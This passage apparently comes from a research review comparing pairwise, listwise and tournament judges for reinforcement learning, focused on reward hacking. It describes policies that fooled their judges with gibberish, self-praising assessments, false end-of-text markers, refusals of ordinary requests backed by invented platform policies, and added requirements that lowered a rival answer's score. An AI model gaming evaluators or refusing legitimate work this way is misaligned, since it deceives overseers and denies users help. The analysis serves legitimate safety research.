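The same system also handles the chance differences that a pairwise judge can produce among equally good outputs. It generates 16 videos per scene and compares every pair, one vehicle and one frame at a time, which takes 120 comparisons per vehicle per frame. A video earns a win only if P exceeds 0.85. If the judge can't distinguish the vehicles, no video wins and all get the same reward. A video's total reward is the average of these win rates, weighted toward larger vehicles. However, because the judge sees only cropped still frames, it can't detect a vehicle that flickers or changes shape between frames.

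### Ranking answers about videos

Shi and colleagues apply ranking to models that answer questions about videos. They started from VLM-RLAIF, an earlier system that trained such a model with PPO against a 13-billion-parameter scalar reward model. In their system, Oracle-RLAIF, the policy writes five answers to a question, and GPT-4o, acting as a listwise judge, ranks them after seeing the video's frames.

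The method doesn't convert those ranks to rewards in the way described for win rates. It also ranks the five answers by how probable the policy finds them, and compares the two orders. If D is a number that falls as an answer moves down the ranking, the calculation is

penalty = 1 − D(policy's rank) / D(GPT-4o's rank)

advantage = average penalty in the group − this answer's penalty

The aim is to make the policy's confidence match GPT-4o's judgement, with mistakes near the top mattering most. In the paper's worked example, D is 1 for the top rank and 0.79, 0.67, 0.58 and 0.52 for the next four. The printed formula for D divides by a logarithm, but getting these values requires multiplying by it. If GPT-4o's favourite answer is the policy's second choice, the penalty is 0.21, and if it is the last choice, 0.48.

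Taken literally, though, this rule can push the policy the wrong way. The following figures apply the published equations to a hypothetical case in which GPT-4o ranks five answers from A to E, and the policy's probabilities give the same order except that B is more probable than A.

| Answer | GPT-4o's rank | Policy's rank | Penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.21 | −0.22 |
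| B | 2 | 1 | −0.26 | +0.25 |
| C, D and E | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 0 | −0.01 |

The best answer, A, has the lowest advantage, so the update would make it less probable and B more probable, worsening the original mistake. Using the printed formula for D changes the sizes of the advantages but not their signs. The paper states that penalties are never negative, but setting B's penalty to zero doesn't help, because A would then be the only answer that the update discourages. Ordinary GRPO avoids this problem because it gives the highest-ranked answer the highest advantage, regardless of its probability under the policy. The trained model did improve, so the code may differ from the published equations.

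Shi and colleagues evaluated the policy on four benchmarks. GPT-3.5 Turbo marked the answers on the first three, and the fourth, Video-MME, is multiple choice. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | MSVD | MSRVTT | ActivityNet | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.2 | 52.4 | 44.1 | 37.5 |
| VLM-RLAIF | 68.5 | 54.2 | 46.1 | 36.9 |
| DPO on GPT-4o's preferences | 64.7 | 53.2 | 40.1 | 41.4 |
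| Oracle-RLAIF | 73.5 | 60.8 | 48.0 | 43.2 |

Oracle-RLAIF beat VLM-RLAIF on all four benchmarks. Video-MME is the fairest test because it needs no AI judge and Shi and colleagues used the original VLM-RLAIF model there. For the other benchmarks, they had to retrain VLM-RLAIF with some scripts missing, and their version did worse than the published one.

The two systems differ in their judge, training algorithm and number of answers per question, so the 6.3-point lead on Video-MME can't be credited to ranking alone. DPO with GPT-4o's preferences got 4.5 of those points without the rank-based loss, which suggests that a stronger judge accounts for much of the lead. But DPO fell below the starting model on MSVD and ActivityNet, so a good judge wasn't enough to improve results on every benchmark. Replacing GPT-4o with PaliGemma 2, an open model with 10 billion parameters, gave 39.9 per cent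 on Video-MME, still above both VLM-RLAIF and the starting model.

Shi and colleagues also ranked the answers by the scores of VLM-RLAIF's reward model and trained on those ranks with the same loss. Training on GPT-4o's ranks worked as well or better on the first three benchmarks, so a developer with access to GPT-4o may not need to train a reward model for this task. The comparison doesn't test ranking against scoring, because both versions used ranks. Testing that would also require a run with the reward model's original scores in ordinary GRPO.

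Shi and colleagues tested accuracy but didn't test whether the models exploited their rewards. VLM-RLAIF scored slightly below the starting model on Video-MME, and they suggest that it may have learned to get higher rewards by using longer answers or certain keywords. That is plausible, but they don't report answer length or how the reward changed during training. They also don't look for habits that GPT-4o might reward wrongly, so their statement that Oracle-RLAIF doesn't suffer from reward model biases has no direct support. GPT-4o has biases too, and a policy trained on its rankings could learn them.

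### Listwise feedback for robots

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, August 2026), a robotics study, compares feedback formats in a more controlled way. A simulated robot arm had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model from OpenAI, judged which images of the robot's attempts showed more progress. The researchers used these judgements to train a scalar reward model, then used that model to train the robot's policy.

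In the listwise version, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked three, four or five images at once. The researchers either fitted the reward model to the whole ranking with Plackett-Luce, or split the ranking into pairs and used Bradley-Terry. Plackett-Luce treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best image, then the best of the rest, and so on. The table gives the average success rate over five random seeds.

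| Feedback | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Rankings of four, Plackett-Luce | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Rankings of four, split into pairs | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| Rankings of five, Plackett-Luce | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| Rankings of five, split into pairs | 89 | 47 | 7 |

No format was best on all three tasks, and results varied so much between seeds that most of these differences could be due to chance. The clearest difference between the two ways of using a ranking was on the button task with five images, at 26 per cent against 7 per cent. The p-value was 0.045, or 0.405 after correcting for the number of comparisons. Katkuri and colleagues conclude that no ranking size or type of reward model is best in every case.

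The listwise runs didn't consistently do better, even though each request to GPT-5.6 Luna covered more images and so gave them more feedback to learn from. The simulator checked success independently of the learned reward, but the researchers didn't investigate whether failed policies had earned high rewards. The finished reward model scored each moment separately, so a robot could exploit it like any other scalar reward.

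## Pairwise and tournament judges for writing and agent tasks

Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models on open-ended tasks, such as essays, travel plans and research reports, using judges that compare outputs. They generally report better results than with judges that score each output alone, but most measured only the quality of the finished model. The clearest evidence about reward hacking comes from Writing-Zero, an Alibaba project in which training against a scalar reward model made some of the writing unreadable.

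### How Writing-Zero's judge works

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-32B-Base, a model not yet trained to follow instructions, to write mainly in Chinese. The pairwise judge started from the same base model. It reads a request and two responses, and writes a few principles for judging that pair, guided by general writing principles in its prompt. It then writes a critique and scores each response from 0 to 10. Only the order of the two scores affects the writing model's training.

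To teach the judge this procedure, Jia and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet assess 1,000 pairs of responses in both orders. Claude gave the higher score to whichever response came first about 60 per cent of the time, so the researchers kept only the roughly 500 pairs where it agreed with the known preference in both orders. They fine-tuned the judge on these examples and then improved it with GRPO. A correct verdict earned +1, or proportionally less if the two scores were less than two points apart, and a wrong verdict earned −1. They had to stop early because the program skipped pairs that the judge always got right or always got wrong, and late in training this was more than 95 per cent of them. The researchers think the judge could probably have been better.

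### A random opponent from the same group

The writer's training rule, bootstrapped relative policy optimisation, is simpler than GRPO. The policy writes a group of responses to one request, and the program picks one at random as the reference. The judge compares every response with this reference. A response that beats it gets an advantage of +1, and any other gets −1. The program doesn't subtract a mean or divide by a standard deviation.

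This amounts to a cheap, noisy version of win rates. Suppose the judge orders 16 responses consistently and the reference itself gets −1. The response in place k then gets +1 for 16 − k of the 16 possible references and −1 for the other k, so its average advantage is

(16 − k)/16 − k/16 = 1 − k/8

This falls from 0.875 for the best response to −1 for the worst in equal steps, as win rates do. It takes 15 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 120.

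The program also discards a request if the results are too lopsided, which can happen when the reference is unusually good, unusually bad, or full of a superficial pattern that the judge overreacts to. With 16 responses, it keeps only groups with between 4 and 12 wins. If the judge is consistent, the top four responses in every remaining group get +1, so a response that comes first by exploiting the judge gets the same +1 as one that comes fourth without exploiting it. Under ordinary GRPO, a single outlier among 16 can get an advantage of 3.87.

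### Gibberish with a high score

For comparison, Jia and colleagues trained the same base model with GRPO against a scalar reward model. They also tried both methods on a model they had first fine-tuned on examples. The table gives results on WritingBench, a public benchmark, and on 211 requests of their own.

| Starting model | Reward | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No reinforcement learning | 6.89 | 1.23 |
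| Base | Scalar | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base | Pairwise | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned | No reinforcement learning | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned | Scalar | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned | Pairwise | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The base model trained on scalar rewards began producing gibberish early in training, yet it has the highest WritingBench score in the table. Jia and colleagues cross out that score because reward hacking probably inflated it. The training reward did not come from WritingBench, so a second evaluator also seems to have overrated the bad writing.

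This model also learned to add long explanations of how well its response met the request, which made up 22 per cent of its average output length (417 of 1,872). The share was lower for the base model trained on pairwise rewards, at 4 per cent (58 of 1,292), than for the model fine-tuned on examples, which was at 10 per cent (125 of 1,251) before reinforcement learning.

The scalar reward model was nevertheless the more accurate judge on fixed test pairs, where guessing would score 50 per cent. It picked the preferred response 64.7 per cent of the time on cultural and creative writing and 62.8 per cent on everyday writing such as text messages, compared with 57.5 and 54.8 per cent for the pairwise judge. Zhao and colleagues found a similar mismatch in judges that accepted empty answers. One possible explanation, which the paper doesn't test, is that the pairwise judge's mistakes were mostly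 random, while the scalar model's consistently favoured features such as self-justification.

The in-house evaluator is also a scalar reward model, which complicates the case against scalar rewards. Jia and colleagues trained it on human preferences between responses to the same 211 requests, and report that its scores agree closely with human judgements. It gave the hacked model a low score, so a judge that scores one response at a time can detect this kind of failure. But no policy was trained against this evaluator, and it might have shown weaknesses too under that pressure.

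The pairwise method's lead also depended on the starting model. When training began from the fine-tuned model, the scalar reward raised the in-house score from 3.31 to 3.69, and the pairwise method's lead shrank from 1.01 points to 0.24. When human raters compared these two trained models on 166 requests, the pairwise-trained model won 28 times, tied 120 times and lost 18 times. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence that the pairwise method is better than the scalar one. The evidence that the pairwise method improved on the fine-tuned model is much stronger, with 47 wins, 106 ties and 13 losses.

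The two training methods also differed in several ways besides comparison:

| | Scalar | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's output | One score | Principles, a critique and two scores |
| Judge's preference data | About 200,000 pairs on many subjects | About 10,000 selected writing pairs |
| Advantage | Distance from the group's mean score | +1 or −1 |
| Filtering | Ordinary GRPO | Drops groups with lopsided results |

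Any of these could have reduced hacking. Training with the scalar reward model under the same rule, with +1 for every response that scored higher than a randomly chosen one, would have shown how much protection came from limiting the advantages and dropping lopsided groups, and how much came from the judge. Even so, Writing-Zero is unusual in documenting a specific hack under one reward and its near absence under another, with the same starting model.

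### Comparing every output with a fixed answer

In April 2025, Xu, Zuo and colleagues at ByteDance proposed Pairwise-RL, a pairwise method with a fixed reference, in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*. Their judge answers two questions: whether the new output is better than the reference, and whether the reference is better. The reward is the average of the probability of "yes" to the first question and the probability of "no" to the second. If the new output and the reference are identical, the reward is one half, even if the judge favors one position or the word "yes".

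The references came from the model before reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model wrote n answers and a pointwise reward model chose the best. In tests on a small model, the overall score after training rose from 39.2 with n = 1 to 41.7 with n = 30, then fell to 41.2 with n = 50. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model's top choices became unreliable when it had too many candidates, which is the best-of-n overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. The differences are small, but they show how a pointwise model's errors can affect a pairwise method that relies on it.

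Xu and colleagues argue that their reward limits hacking because, like RewardDance's, it levels off once an output clearly beats its reference. Pairwise-RL uses PPO. The leveling off would offer less protection in ordinary GRPO, where dividing by the group's standard deviation makes small differences in reward large again. A fixed reference also becomes less useful as the policy improves. Jia and colleagues decided against taking references from earlier training steps because the policy soon surpasses them.

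A 70-billion-parameter model trained with Pairwise-RL scored 52.3 overall on ByteDance's internal tests, compared with 50.9 for PPO with a pointwise reward model. On public benchmarks, Pairwise-RL gained 4.0 points on KOR-Bench, a reasoning test, and 3.0 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but lost 1.5 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. Xu and colleagues credit the improvement in reasoning mainly to reduced reward hacking. They also say the judge was robust enough to allow a very small KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.001). But they don't report measuring hacking in either run, so these results are evidence only about final quality.

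That modest gain may have other explanations. The pairwise judge was more accurate on two of three test sets, by about 4 percentage points. PPO also uses a value network, which predicts the reward while the policy is still writing, and in Pairwise-RL this network was given the reference answer. Without that answer, the small model's scores fell on five of six measures, by 2 to 3 points each.

### Tournaments between agents

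Comparing every pair of outputs takes a lot of computation when each output is a long record of an agent's work. An agent is a language model that plans and uses tools, for example to look up trains or search the web. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to plan journeys and write research reports. Their judge, Qwen3-Max, reads two complete attempts, including the reasoning, tool calls and final answers. It scores the pair once in each order, and the program adds up the scores.

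As in image generation, the argument for comparison is that pointwise scores are compressed, and here a measurement supports it. When Zhang and colleagues had a pointwise judge repeatedly score the same attempts, its scores for a single attempt varied about as much as the scores of different attempts in the group. With that much noise, much of what GRPO reinforces is due to chance.

The table compares five ways to rank a group of eight attempts. Its last column shows how often the trained agent's travel plans beat plans from strong commercial models, excluding ties. Before reinforcement learning, the figure was 16.4 per cent.

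| Scheme | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Round robin: every attempt meets every other | 28 | 32.9% |
| Seeded knockout: one loss eliminates | 14 | 32.5% |
| Double elimination: two losses eliminate | 14 | 30.2% |
| Swiss system: attempts with equal records meet | 12 | 28.3% |
| Anchor: every attempt meets one reference | 7 | 27.8% |

The seeded knockout did almost as well as the round robin with half the comparisons. It first compares seven attempts with an anchor, which the policy produces by always choosing the most probable next token. These results determine the seeds, and the first round pairs the highest seed with the lowest so that the best attempts don't eliminate each other early. An attempt's final rank depends on how far it advances in the knockout, with average scores breaking ties. The program converts the ranks into evenly spaced rewards.

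With groups of 16, the knockout takes 30 comparisons and a round robin takes 120. The larger groups raised the travel win rate to 41.8 per cent. Ordinary GRPO with pointwise scores reached 16.4 per cent, no better than the starting model, and GSPO, a related algorithm, reached 17.2 per cent.

These gains are large, but the judges didn't have the same information. The pointwise judge scored only the final answer, while the pairwise judge also saw the reasoning and tool calls, which the evaluation covered too. Qwen3-Max, the judge used in training, was also one of the two models that performed the evaluation, so half of the measure came from it. Zhang and colleagues found that their automatic evaluation agreed with people 73.9 per cent of the time, which makes it unlikely that the whole improvement is an artefact but doesn't show how much of it came from pairwise comparison.

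On research reports, the agent trained with ArenaRL won 64.3 per cent of its comparisons and the one trained with GRPO won 25.2 per cent, counting only tasks where the agent produced a valid answer. The ArenaRL agent did so on 99 per cent of the 100 tasks and the GRPO agent on 17 per cent, down from 32 per cent before reinforcement learning. Agents often failed because they exceeded their context limit, the amount of text a model can process at once. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pointwise scores tend to reward length, which could make such failures more common. That would be reward hacking, but they don't show that longer attempts earned higher rewards.

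ArenaRL also tested essays and other writing, where there are no tool calls for the pointwise judge to miss. The average score was 80.3 for ArenaRL and 73.6 for GRPO. Six of the ten scores in that average come from WritingBench, the benchmark that gave a high score to gibberish in Writing-Zero. ArenaRL's results are therefore evidence of better final performance, but they provide little direct evidence about hacking.

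### Tournaments with the same judge throughout

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) controlled more of these differences in *Tournament-GRPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports using web searches, and Qwen2.5-72B judged eight reports per question against a fixed rubric. Every method used the same judge model, training data and number of steps, but the methods differed in what they asked the judge and how they turned its verdicts into rewards.

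In the simplest tournament, the program pairs the eight reports at random. Each winner gets one point and goes on to the next round. This takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 judgements. The program can repeat the tournament with new draws and add up the points. In another version, the judge sees four reports at a time and picks two, which takes three judgements.

Points from a single knockout favour the winner more strongly than win rates from a round robin do. The champion gets 3 points, the runner-up 2, the other two semi-finalists 1 each and the remaining four reports nothing. GRPO turns these points into advantages of +2.02, +1.07, +0.12 and −0.83. With win rates from a consistent ranking, the best of eight reports would get +1.53. If one report wins by exploiting the judge, a knockout reinforces it more than a round robin would. The points also depend partly on the luck of the draw, since the second-best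 report has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and getting no points.

The table gives overall scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports, at two points in training. The untrained model scored 32.13. GDPO is a variant of GRPO that normalises each of several rewards separately.

| Reward | Step 600 | Step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score, GRPO | 38.60 | 32.14 |
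| A score per criterion, GRPO | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| A score per criterion, GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Win rate over all 28 pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Three knockouts, 21 judgements | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Four knockouts, 28 judgements | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| Eight tournaments in groups of four, 24 judgements | 41.17 | 55.09 |

By step 1,100, the best tournament led the best pointwise method by 4.38 points. Part of that lead comes from choosing the best of ten tournament settings after seeing the results. The ten settings averaged 51.8 at that step, only 1.1 points above GDPO. Each setting was run only once, and scores changed a lot between the two checkpoints, so the differences between settings are weak evidence of which is better. Tournaments also beat the full round robin here, whereas in ArenaRL the round robin did slightly better.

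Comparing all pairs had a clear advantage over pointwise scoring at step 600 but none over GDPO at step 1,100. So a pointwise judge can eventually do as well, at least on this benchmark, when it scores each criterion and training normalises those scores separately. The pointwise runs were also much faster, taking about 11 hours on average to reach step 600, compared with 68 hours for three knockouts and 89 for all pairs.

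The judge model used in training also graded the test, so Yang, Chen and colleagues regraded the step-600 reports with Qwen3-30B, which hadn't been used as a judge in training. Four versions of the tournament, run in groups of four with one to four repeats, scored between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for all pairs and 33.5 for the best pointwise method. This is good evidence that the tournaments' lead at that stage didn't come only from the training judge's bias, although both judges belong to the Qwen family. The leads were much smaller on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, where the best tournament scored 52.5, all pairs 51.7 and the best pointwise method 50.6.

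The run with a single overall score most resembles reward hacking, because it improved to 38.60 and then fell back to the level of the untrained model. But unstable training could also cause that decline, and the published comparison doesn't show whether the training reward kept rising. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about final quality than about resistance to hacking.

### Safe use of tools

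*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) used a pairwise judge to train agents to refuse harmful tasks. Its method, MOSAIC, lets an agent write out a safety check before it acts and gives it a tool for refusing. The agent attempts each task four times, and GPT-4o compares all six pairs of attempts. An attempt gets 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie, with separate adjustments for format and length.

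To test the effect of comparison, Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B again with a judge that labelled each attempt "appropriate" or "inappropriate". The prompt injections in the table are malicious instructions placed in either the user's request or a tool's output.

| Result after training | Pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 87% | 79% |
| Harm score, from 0 to 1 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
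| Injections in the request that succeeded | 42% | 51% |
| Injections in tool output that succeeded | 33% | 44% |
| Score on harmless tasks not refused | 0.61 | 0.54 |

The pairwise judge did better in every row, but only the last two differences are clearly larger than the variation between runs. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the pairwise training six times, and the share of harmful tasks refused ranged from 75 to 94 per cent. They trained with the pointwise judge only once, and its result of 79 per cent falls within that range.

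The pointwise judge also had an unnecessary handicap, because it could give only two labels. If each attempt had an 80 per cent chance of being appropriate, all four would get the same label 41 per cent of the time, and the judge would contribute nothing to the update. A score from 1 to 10 could have separated some of those attempts without any comparison. The pairwise judge had a milder version of the problem, since the share of pairs it called equal rose from about 50 to 75 per cent during training. The ablation measures safety and usefulness after training, but not whether either policy learned to exploit its judge.

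### Scoring all the answers in one pass

A judge can also read several answers together and still return a number for each. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, built such a reward model for answers to questions about images and video. It receives the question and all the answers as one sequence, with a marker between them, and a small extra network turns the model's internal state at the end of each answer into a score. If r_best is the score of the answer that people preferred, the training loss is

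−log(e^(r_best) / Σ e^(r_i))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss when there are two answers. With more than two, it trains the model to pick the best answer and doesn't use the order of the rest.

Joint scoring was up to 3.9 times as fast as scoring each answer separately for four answers about a video, because the model processes the image or video only once. However, the model processes the answers from left to right, so it scores the first without any information about the others, and only the last score can take all the answers into account. The researchers shuffled the answers during training to discourage a preference for any position.

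Scoring answers jointly evidently helps some models much more than others. On the same 73,000 training examples, it raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 54.0 to 64.8 per cent with Molmo2-4B as the base model. With Qwen3-VL-4B, it raised the average only from 63.0 to 65.1 per cent, and separate scoring was better on three of the six benchmarks.

Yang, Ma and colleagues then used GRPO to train Molmo2-4B with each kind of reward model, sampling four answers per question. For separate scoring, they tried several configurations and reported the best.

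| Open-ended benchmark | Before training | Separate scoring | Joint scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision, win rate | 54.6 | 55.8 | 60.2 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 92.4 | 91.6 | 97.0 |
| MMHal, from 0 to 6 | 3.98 | 4.17 | 4.25 |

Joint scoring gave the larger improvement on all three. It also preserved performance on 24 standard benchmarks, while separate scoring lowered scores on several of them. A GPT-4 model graded the open-ended answers. These results measure final quality, and differences in reward model accuracy could explain much of the gap if the separate reward model was as weak as the one in the matched test.

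The researchers also cite the reward on validation questions, which rose steadily with joint scoring and stayed flat or unstable with separate scoring. Instability is a problem for training, but a rising reward doesn't show that a judge resists hacking. The rise is especially hard to interpret here because this loss, like Bradley-Terry, doesn't make average scores comparable across groups.

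## Scoring and comparing judges under the same training pipeline

Most of the experiments on writing and agents changed several other things along with the judge's format. In March 2026, researchers at Meta and Yale held more of these constant. They used labels from the same gold judge to train some judges to score answers and others to compare them, then trained policies against both kinds with GRPO. Policies exploited both kinds of judge, and the policies that looked most successful had also learned to fool the gold judge.

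### Judges trained to imitate a gold judge

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, also the stronger verifier in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments. For the pointwise part of the study, it gave each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to reproduce these scores. As in the original gold-judge design, the policy trained only against the smaller judge, while gpt-oss-120b scored the policy's outputs separately.

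Some of the judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. The non-reasoning judges learned only from the gold judge's scores. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, a step called distillation, and then trained with GRPO on a reward for matching the gold judge's scores.

The policies were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, trained for up to 1,200 steps. The researchers had seen policies try to manipulate the judge in preliminary runs, so they wrote a defensive prompt. It marked where the answer began and ended, and told the judge to treat any answer crafted to obtain a high score as very poor.

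### Scores without reasoning

Given enough steps, most policies earned the maximum score of 9 from their non-reasoning judge, but the gold judge's scores showed that training ended in severe reward hacking for all three policies and every size of training judge. With larger judges, the hacking came later and the gold judge's score reached a higher peak first, much as Gao and colleagues found with larger reward models, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it.

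A KL penalty didn't prevent reward hacking either. The researchers tried four weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with the largest judge and the Llama policy, and found similar hacking each time. They also had the gold judge write a rubric for each instruction and gave the rubrics to the 14-billion-parameter judge. Before fine-tuning, the rubrics raised this judge's agreement with the gold judge from 42 to 61, where 100 is perfect. After fine-tuning, they raised it only from 88 to 90. Policies trained against the judge with rubrics hacked it in much the same way.

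Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar benefit from size without relying on a gold judge. The policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, solved school mathematics problems with known answers. The judges had to say whether each solution was correct, without reasoning first or seeing the reference answer. Wang measured how far training had fooled a judge with

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

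where F is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and F₀ is that share before training. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the judge accepts every wrong answer. For the smaller policy, h levelled off at 0.98 with a Qwen2.5 judge of 1.5 billion parameters, 0.82 with one of 3 billion and 0.37 with one of 7 billion. But size mattered less across families, since h reached 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 0.85 with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge.

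### Refusals that earn top marks

The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to prevent reward hacking. Policies trained against them earned nearly the maximum score from their own judge, and their scores from the gold judge also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

The Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge began refusing ordinary requests, claiming that a platform policy forbade them. After each refusal, it wrote text suggesting that the answer had ended, added an assessment praising the refusal, and invented a policy that prohibited exactly what the user had requested. The researchers examined more than 100 outputs and found this strategy throughout. In their published example, the gold judge accepted the invented policy and gave the refusal a 9.

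Someone looking only at the two score curves would have concluded that the policy was improving and that the reasoning judge had prevented hacking. The scores probably accelerated late in the run because the policy had learned this strategy. A run that ended at step 500 would have looked like slow, healthy progress.

The exploit was also hard to block. The researchers changed the format, content and structure of the gold judge's prompt and added rules aimed at this pattern. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, still failed to detect it, even though OpenAI had trained the model with prompt injection in mind.

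### Why distillation mattered

Reasoning alone didn't produce policies that the gold judge rated highly. The table compares several of the judges.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies, as rated by the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Severe hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Similar hacking |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | High and rising scores |
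| 8B, distilled reasoning | 89.3 | High and rising scores |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Hacking like that with non-reasoning judges |

Agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers didn't predict how well a judge would work in training. The 4-billion-parameter distilled judge and the 8-billion-parameter judge without distillation agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, but only the first produced policies that the gold judge rated highly. The non-reasoning judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but policies still hacked it.

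The amount of reasoning also mattered. The researchers distilled three 8-billion-parameter judges from gold-judge reasoning of different lengths. The judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before scoring an answer, and their agreement with the gold judge was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3. Policies trained against the judge with the shortest reasoning earned high training scores soonest and hacked more severely than those trained against the 200-token judge. Policies trained against the judge with the longest reasoning got the best results under the gold judge. The judge with the shortest reasoning also had less training data, about 125,000 examples compared with about 165,000 for each of the others, so reasoning length may not explain the whole difference. Size mattered even for reasoning judges, since policies trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter one eventually got worse under the gold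 judge.

The researchers conclude that training an effective judge requires access to the gold judge's reasoning. They may be right, but the outputs they inspected suggest a less encouraging explanation. A judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, such as accepting an invented policy as real. A model trained against this copy would then learn exploits that also work on the gold judge. Both explanations predict that distillation leads to higher scores from the gold judge, so those scores can't distinguish them.

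### The same pipeline with comparisons

The researchers used Qwen3-8B for the pairwise judges and kept the rest of the pipeline much the same. The gold judge labelled the better of two answers, and the smaller judge learned to pick the same one, either immediately or after distilled reasoning. On fixed pairs, the non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge 90.0 per cent of the time and the reasoning judge 94.8 per cent. The researchers then trained the Llama policy on win rates within each group.

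Win rates make hacking harder to notice in the training logs. Every comparison has one winner, so the average win rate in a group is always one half, however good or bad the answers become. A pointwise score that climbs to 9 out of 9 gives developers a reason to suspect hacking. To track progress, the researchers compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's during validation.

The results matched those for scoring. The policy severely hacked the non-reasoning judge, as measured by the gold judge. The policy trained against the reasoning judge again learned to manipulate the gold judge, and so did very well under it.

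The researchers also tested the policies trained against reasoning judges on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The baseline is Gemini 2.0 Flash for 250 creative writing requests and o3-mini for 500 difficult questions, mostly about subjects like software and mathematics. A score of 50 means the model does as well as the baseline. The first two columns of scores include the benchmark's adjustment for style, such as length and formatting.

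| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts | Creative, unadjusted | Hard, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama policy, pairwise 8B judge | 90.8 | 86.2 | 99.2 | 97.2 |
| Llama policy, pointwise 4B judge | 89.6 | 39.1 | 85.6 | 34.4 |
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 | 89.3 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 | 67.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.5 | 9.2 | 12.3 | 8.9 |

When an 8-billion-parameter model matches o3 on difficult questions, the result alone is reason for suspicion. Here the policy's answer includes extra requirements that it already meets, presented as part of the user's request. The baseline's answer doesn't meet them because the user never asked for them, so GPT-4.1 gives it a lower score. The policy also writes many false end-of-text markers and repeatedly states that its answer is correct.

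This exploit takes advantage of the comparison between answers. A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, so a policy can raise its own score but can't lower a competitor's. A pairwise judge is given both answers in the same prompt, which lets one answer change the standard applied to the other. Listwise judges could have the same weakness on a larger scale, since one answer might lower the rank of every other answer in the group, but the experiments didn't test this.

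Forcing the pairwise judge to choose might also have helped the exploit develop. Once a pointwise judge gives every answer in a group a 9, there is no reward signal left. The pairwise judge's prompt doesn't allow ties, so it has to pick winners even when every answer uses the same trick, and training can keep reinforcing the version that beats the others. This could explain the much higher score on hard prompts, but the two judges also differed in size, and the researchers give no Arena-Hard result for a policy trained against the 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge.

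### How much the pairwise result shows

The researchers used one policy and one size of judge in the pairwise part, which they describe as an initial investigation. Training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise one, so they didn't attempt larger experiments. The pointwise exploit also depended on the policy, since the two Qwen policies trained against reasoning judges scored lower on Arena-Hard than the Llama one. These runs are too limited to show that pairwise judges are generally easier to exploit.

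The policy severely hacked the non-reasoning pairwise judge, even though this judge had the features that supporters of ranking-based judges usually credit with resisting hacking. It read the two answers together, agreed with the gold judge on nine pairs out of ten, and supplied win rates that ignored how large the differences were. Comparison alone therefore doesn't guarantee protection, though one failure can't show how often it helps.

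Writing-Zero had the opposite result, but it compared a pairwise judge that reasoned before giving a verdict with a scalar reward model that didn't. That difference seems important because, in the Meta and Yale results, judges that reasoned produced very different policies from judges that didn't, whether they scored answers or compared them.

### What a rising gold score can hide

Suppose a policy's answers get 4 points worse, but both the training judge and the gold judge overrate them by 7 points more than before. Both scores rise by 3. The usual test for overoptimisation is whether the proxy score rises while the gold score falls, so it would miss this hacking. A falling gold score is good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a rising one means either that the answers have improved or that the policy is exploiting errors the two judges share.

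*Checking the Checkers* says the reasoning judges moved the hacking to the gold judge, and lists guarding against this as an open problem. It also qualifies earlier gold-judge experiments, whose findings of hacking still stand, but when a method keeps the gold score high, researchers need other evidence that the outputs are good. In this study, that evidence came from reading the outputs.

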